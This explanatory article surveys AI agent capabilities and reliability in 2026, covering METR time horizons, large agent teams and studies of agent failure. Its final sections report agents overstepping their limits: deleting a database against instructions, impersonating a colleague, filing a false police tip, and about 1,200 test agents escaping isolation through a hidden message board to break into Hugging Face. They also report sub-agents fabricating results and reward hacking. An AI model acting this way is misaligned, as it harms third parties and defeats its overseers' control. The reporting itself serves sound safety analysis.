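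The measured gap between the two usual horizons is often wider than the model predicts:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | 4 |
| Half-life model | T | 0.322 × T | 3.1 |

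The row for Opus 4.5 uses its first published results, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was no better than that of older models.

Some of that gap comes from the curve METR fits to the results. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data describe a strictly better agent. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its curve has too few parameters to fit the two horizons independently.

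Another part of the gap is probably real. GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others, which is hard to explain if every minute carries the same risk of failure. Some tasks are harder for an agent than others of the same length. Ord acknowledges this, noting that the success rate across a mixture of easy and hard tasks falls more slowly than it would with any single half-life. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and leave out how much the hard tasks shorten the horizon. METR's own checks, however, mostly suggest that the published horizons are too short.

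The estimates differ even more at higher success rates. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time will have to test it on the actual job.

Ord also compared agents with people. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is about 0.4%, even further below the observed rate. People may be better than agents at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. The results also pool people of different abilities, which would make the success rate fall more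 slowly even if each person had a constant failure rate.

### How solid the numbers are

METR's confidence intervals are very wide. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few failures were left to show where its limit was.

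The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. In a March note, METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is so small and biased, and the tasks so contrived, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

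A reanalysis from November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tests part of this criticism. The original method treats each human time as exactly known and ignores people who tried a task and failed. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

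The doubling time depends on ratios, so it wouldn't change if every task took a person half as long as METR thinks. Every model's horizon would halve, but the growth rate would stay the same. The trend changes only if the percentage error in METR's estimates varies with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule this out. In that case, the longest tasks would take an average professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and the true growth would be faster.

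The trend on METR's kind of task is clearly exponential, but its exact speed depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

### Success rates in real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Real tasks often have neither, and they tend to depend on other people's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the first detailed figures on how often agents succeed at tasks that a company's own researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person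 had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

A November follow-up under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded with no human intervention:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

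Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates cover tasks of all lengths, so agents may do well at monitoring partly because many monitoring jobs are short.

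OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), fitting METR's curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and fitting it to the October figures gives about 2 hours 15 minutes. That is a 2.6-fold rise in seven months, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would produce a 3.8-fold rise. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points and extended to tasks much shorter than either, but both the level and the growth come out well below the benchmark's.

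In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work, the length of task agents finish 80% of the time, is about nine minutes inside Google. The figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for the same period are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, overshoots by more than a hundredfold. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the scenario implied, so the gap is widening.

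A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it sounds, because it amounts to a lag of about five doublings, which is 18 months at the November rate or three years at the old one. Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important than the claim about size, but it is less certain because it covers only a few months.

Naam estimated the benchmark side of the comparison indirectly, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is about four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

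Much of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times people who have never seen the project before, whom it compares to new hires or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the project well, a 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

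Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI's September post describes staff handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder work, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Success rates can also rise faster than ability, when researchers learn which requests fail and stop making them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that, for this reason, its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

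METR rejects the popular reading of its chart, that an agent with a one-week horizon can do an employee's work for a week, and none of these replies supports that reading. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and an environment that changes during the work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau. That result, from early 2025, counts against Naam's view that the gap keeps growing, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

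### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update included some tasks without a simple right answer, chosen because automating AI research would require them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In the first, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

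Designing a useful test means working out what researchers don't yet know and which result would change their minds. Agents get little practice at this in training because software can't score it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short. OpenAI similarly reports that its own agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that they sometimes hand over work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

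Two tasks are too few to support a trend, and METR's staff may judge test designs strictly, since designing tests is their job. A time horizon may also be the wrong measure here, because an agent can fail at grading a philosophical argument, which might take an expert minutes, yet succeed at programming jobs that take a week.

### Beyond a week

Cotra suggests that the time horizon may stop being meaningful for projects that take a person several weeks or more. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and several people can't usefully split the work because each step depends on the result of the last. But in a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the stock records, using a written plan for how the parts fit together. Cotra thinks most software projects that take many months are probably bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

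If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written tasks don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring such projects by how long a large team of people would need, so that jobs that split easily would count as shorter.

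## What agents have done, alone and in large teams

In 2026 AI companies gave agents several projects that would have taken people months or years, often with many agents working at once. The clearest successes came on tasks where something other than the agents could check the answer.

### A mathematical proof

The largest team solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In their solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches thin, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

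OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set agents to work on every open prize problem and a few others. The agents used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and message others in their own group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Solving version A or B means proving that the fluid always stays smooth, while solving C or D means proving that it can break down. OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to separate groups of agents.

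Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. This surprised the staff, who moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

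The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

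Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing, which uses the outside force in the equations to make the fluid break down. Most experts had left that force out of the problem, Scientific American reports. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, took up the method, using language models heavily, and in August proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Rumours about their work prompted OpenAI's effort, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

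Buckmaster objected that almost nobody else was taking this route, and that one would not expect a model given only the problem statement to find it in a few days. The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster does not know whether OpenAI used that data and has not accused anyone of doing so. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it became public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

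Versions C and D both allow an outside force, so agents told to prove them had a reason to try one even without a tip. But the rumour clearly influenced OpenAI's decision to attack the problem that week, and outsiders can't easily check what the model was trained on.

### A search for new enzymes

Anthropic's biology laboratory used a large team of AI agents to read more data than people could. Its scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary search programs sort genes by features that scientists chose in advance, so they miss other kinds of oddities. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an expert could notice such oddities by reading the sequences, but could not read billions of sequences.

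About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used roughly 210 million tokens, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, chose about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20. In the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a stretch that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for the scientists. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

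People did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus makes the repeats into separate short RNA molecules during infection, which suggests that the repeats have a function. At the time of the announcement, nobody knew what that function was. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known. The new part was the repeats and a partner gene next to them.

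Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its results but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts about them. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

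Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he said he finds it more plausible that people guided the search much more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human input as "only high-level direction", but the scientists did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six people who wrote the research paper are senior molecular biologists. They knew which enzyme family was worth searching and which of the 20 reports deserved months of laboratory time.

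The agent's literature search could show only that nobody had published the finding. Even if the Copenhagen team made it first, the agents took less than a day to find something that specialists considered worth years of study.

### An operating system for $916

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built a working computer operating system from scratch, for $916.92 at the prices it charges customers. The run used 93 sub-agents and 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash, at about six cents a call (Google, 2026, *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)*). It took 12 hours, according to a Google post quoted in mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026). The system passed its main test, which was to run the video game Doom.

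The team had seven roles. A "sentinel" turned the request into a clear goal and restarted agents that got stuck. An "orchestrator" divided the work into milestones and assigned them but wrote no code. "Explorers" planned each part, "workers" wrote it, "reviewers" looked for design faults, and "critics" tried to break it. Before the team could declare the job finished, an "auditor" had to check that the code did not merely fake the output that the tests expected. After the orchestrator had started a set number of sub-agents, it wrote its notes to files and launched a successor with an empty context window.

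Google added some of these protections after an earlier attempt finished suspiciously fast. The agents had been reading conversations from past runs that the staff had forgotten to delete.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, examined Google's announcement in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* Google had advertised "a single prompt", but disclosed further down in its post that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. The $916 excludes the work of writing that prompt and any failed attempts. Google said nobody guided or corrected the final run, but it did not define what would count as intervention or say whether anyone had restarted the run by hand. It did not release the code or logs. Simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, so the agents may have copied one or reproduced one from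 training. Google reported no comparison that would rule this out.

Running Doom is also a weak test of whether people could maintain the software. METR (2025) examined agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that the agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because it lacked tests or was of poor quality. Google acknowledges that the operating system lacks many standard features and that its code falls short of what experienced developers would write.

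Even so, Rabanser and colleagues think the run adds to the evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They class it as an open-world evaluation, a trial on a long, realistic task that researchers judge by closely examining one or a few runs. Benchmarks can't test tasks this large because repeating them hundreds of times would cost too much. In April 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduced CRUX, a project started by a group of academics and other researchers to run such evaluations independently.

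### A routine laboratory job

Most commercial tasks are much smaller. Chemists, for example, often pay a contract laboratory to test a compound and then have to interpret the instrument readings themselves. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving this interpretation to Claude Opus 5, a commercially available model. Staff supplied raw files from two kinds of instrument and a two-sentence prompt. Claude analyzed the two sets of data in parallel, finishing one in 23 minutes and the other in 19. It put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% in the laboratory's own analysis, and its hydrogen counts also matched. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude had to work out an undocumented file format to do this.

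A short prompt was enough here because the job has a standard method and a definite answer. In the larger project in the same announcement, Claude was to design new proteins that attach to chosen targets. Anthropic gave it a protocol of about 16,000 words and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### How teams are organised

The simplest kind of team makes many separate attempts at the same problem and keeps any that succeed. OpenAI's groups worked partly like this. The agents don't have to wait for each other, and a bad idea in one group doesn't harm the others.

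A team can also divide the job into parts. This was easy in the enzyme search, because an agent can study one enzyme without knowing what another agent has found. It is harder with an operating system, where the code that stores files has to work with the code that manages memory. Errors compound across parts, as they do across the steps of a run. With 20 parts that are each right 95% of the time, the whole job is right 36% of the time. If a checker catches four out of five faults and has them repaired, each part is right 99% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time.

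Separate checkers are now standard in agent teams. Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in 2026, has a coordinating agent, specialist sub-agents and a reviewer that checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results, according to R&D World. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on research into human organisations to argue that producing work should be kept separate from evaluating it, because combining the two can create conflicting incentives.

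Agents in a team also need a way to learn what the others have found. If every agent could write to every other, a team of 93 would have 4,278 pairs of agents in contact, and a team of 10,000 would have about 50 million. Teams therefore pass information through a coordinator, shared files or small groups, though the summaries may leave out details.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 500 attempts this is 99.3%. A system can therefore be very reliable even if its model fails on almost every attempt, as long as somebody pays for the extra attempts. Harder tasks can require far more attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is 0.01%, it takes about 46,000 attempts to reach a 99% chance of at least one success.

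Somebody then has to find the good answers, which on average number five among the 500 attempts. If the answers are formal proofs, Lean can pick out the good ones. But suppose the checker is another language model that accepts every good answer and 2% of the bad ones. It would accept about ten bad answers along with the five good ones, so only about a third of the answers it accepts would be right.

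The attempts must also fail for different reasons. Suppose that half the problems of some kind fall in a blind spot where the model never succeeds, and that it has a 2% chance per attempt on the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but repetition helps much less:

| Attempts | Independent, 1% each | Blind spot on half the problems, 2% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
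| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Real agents behave somewhat like the right-hand column, as GPT-5 did when it failed some of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt.

Törnberg warns that agents with the same underlying model and training data can also make the same mistake when checking work, so a hundred of them agreeing may be little better evidence than one. He recommends using reviewers built on different companies' models and recording each one's judgment before it sees the others'. He also cites work showing that groups that communicate more can settle on a wrong answer sooner. OpenAI's approach of letting groups explore separately before sharing ideas was a sensible compromise.

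### Whether larger teams keep helping

According to Noahpinion, Ramez Naam, whose comparison of benchmarks with real work appeared in the previous section, has argued in a follow-up post that agent swarms are less effective than many people believe. There are good reasons to expect diminishing returns from adding agents. Some steps have to wait for others, and if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can finish it at most ten times faster than one agent. Coordination reduces that gain, and blind spots shared by the agents limit what extra attempts can add.

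Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, points out that AI models could not add reliably in 2023 and have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He attributes their success in mathematics to persistence and an ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, and he expects both to work in AI research too. A large team of agents can persist through thousands of unpromising leads that a human mathematician would never have time to try.

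The Navier–Stokes run shows that teams this large can be useful, but it doesn't show how much the size mattered. The Euler problem took at most about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours) and Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000, but the second problem was harder and the model improved partway through. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison run with 500 agents, which might have succeeded a few days later or never. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because Lean can reject a wrong proof even if many agents accept it.

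### Open-ended research

Much research has no such checker. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a CRUX study published in August. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who had written the original then graded the agent's version as conference reviewers would. The group calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not find the answers online, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

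One paper was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for computing, and sub-agents to help. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

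The graders gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents discarded these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and decided, with more than 100 hours left, to write a paper arguing that no good detector could be found. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model calls unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

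The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators beforehand how the engineering would go, and nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. They had earlier seen an agent with a similar setup build an iPhone app and release it on its own.

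A weak harness doesn't seem to explain the failures. The researchers repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and got another poor paper, although this agent at least found real data. It spent all $3,000 of its budget in just over two days. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a more rigid team, in which six agents handled successive stages of research. Three of the four projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at an experimental conference for work with AI systems as lead authors.

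Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The models they tested were older than the one that solved Navier–Stokes. The group could not properly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

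As the agents worked, AI reviewers read draft after draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. A reliable AI reviewer could eventually provide the score that reinforcement learning needs for this kind of work. These experiments can't show whether such a reviewer exists yet, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

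## How independent action goes wrong

Because an agent acts directly, its mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked them, and the agent then bases its next steps on the result. An agent that refunds the wrong order may then change the stock records to match and email the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions two real cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

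Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't undo the agent's actions in outside systems, and that the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

They also describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it: renaming the account and messaging the wrong person. A shorter time limit would have reduced the waiting but would not have prevented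 either action.

### Where errors enter a run

Wang and colleagues' main evidence comes from 95 failed runs. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure. These errors typically occurred early in the run, and agents ignored evidence that they had gone wrong.

| Kind of fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Fabrication of a fact, result or check | 25 |
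| Misread or dropped observation | 10 |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 |
| Faulty tool or connection | 7 |
| Defective instructions | 4 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 |

The fault arose while agents were carrying out an action in 34 runs, planning in 24, and taking on the task in 13. In 71 runs, it first corrupted the agents' own understanding of the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed. Human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Wang and colleagues traced the fault to an earlier step in 37 of these, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the agent acted on at the marked step.

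An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, mostly by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. When agents replanned, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so they went back into the same loop. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to correct 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

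Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they did not rerun any with a reviewer. The agents were also answering questions and programming in sandboxes, where they had almost no chance to affect outside systems. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how errors start but very little about how much damage they do.

### Inability, misreading and overreach

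Failures also differ in what the agent was trying to do, so they need different remedies. Inability means the agent takes a wrong step towards the right goal and doesn't notice. Misreading means it pursues a goal other than the one its user meant. Overreach means it meets a restriction and works around it instead of stopping. Better checking helps with inability, but a checker that misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent will approve a misreading. Preventing overreach requires limits that hold even when the agent looks for a way past them.

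A single run can combine inability with unauthorised action. In one run, an agent sent Alex's message to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer, both of which were failures of ability. It also renamed the account, which the task did not authorise.

Garbled instructions caused some of the misreadings in Wang and colleagues' sample. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a corrupted version of the task or a different task altogether, so the agents doing the work never received the original question.

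An agent that misreads its situation can do more harm if it is good at its job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In one case, SecurityWeek reports, the model treated the systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. A careful human tester given the same false description would probably have questioned it sooner. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of Claude's activity and found no further cases as serious.

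### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some less severe incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got past restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given.

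In the best-known incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone nearby who matched the description. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

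I'd call this mostly a misreading, since nobody wanted example tasks that involved lying to detectives. It wasn't a clear case of overreach, because Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. In a separate run, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form and submitted it anyway, which fits the definition of overreach much better.

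Anthropic says these incidents had minimal real-world impact, but the White House described "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal tests and is fixing or removing training tasks that rewarded models for getting round tool restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*.

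### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents took part, according to Törnberg, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. But they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about the test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the intrusion.

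OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly explains the break-in. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from that group. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the right answer through reward hacking, but some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so continuing the break-in did not improve their scores.

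This was overreach, because some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their permission. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed that against reaching the goal. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

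People missed several chances to intervene. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board. Repairs accidentally wiped it, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and three days later a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped.

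OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that use tools. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the incident, but the company says the suit has no merit.

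The incident doesn't show how often agents sold to customers would do this. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That is encouraging for customers, but it also means that much of the restraint came from protections outside the model, which OpenAI had left out of the earlier test.

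### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do, and reliability is how dependably the agent does it. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts at the same five tasks. Agent A always completes the same three tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B completes each task three times out of five. A user can learn which tasks to give agent A, but has to check everything agent B does.

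Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a formula for consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the success rate on task t. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04. This is one of twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
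| Robustness | Does success survive changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match results? | Calibration, discrimination, a score combining both |
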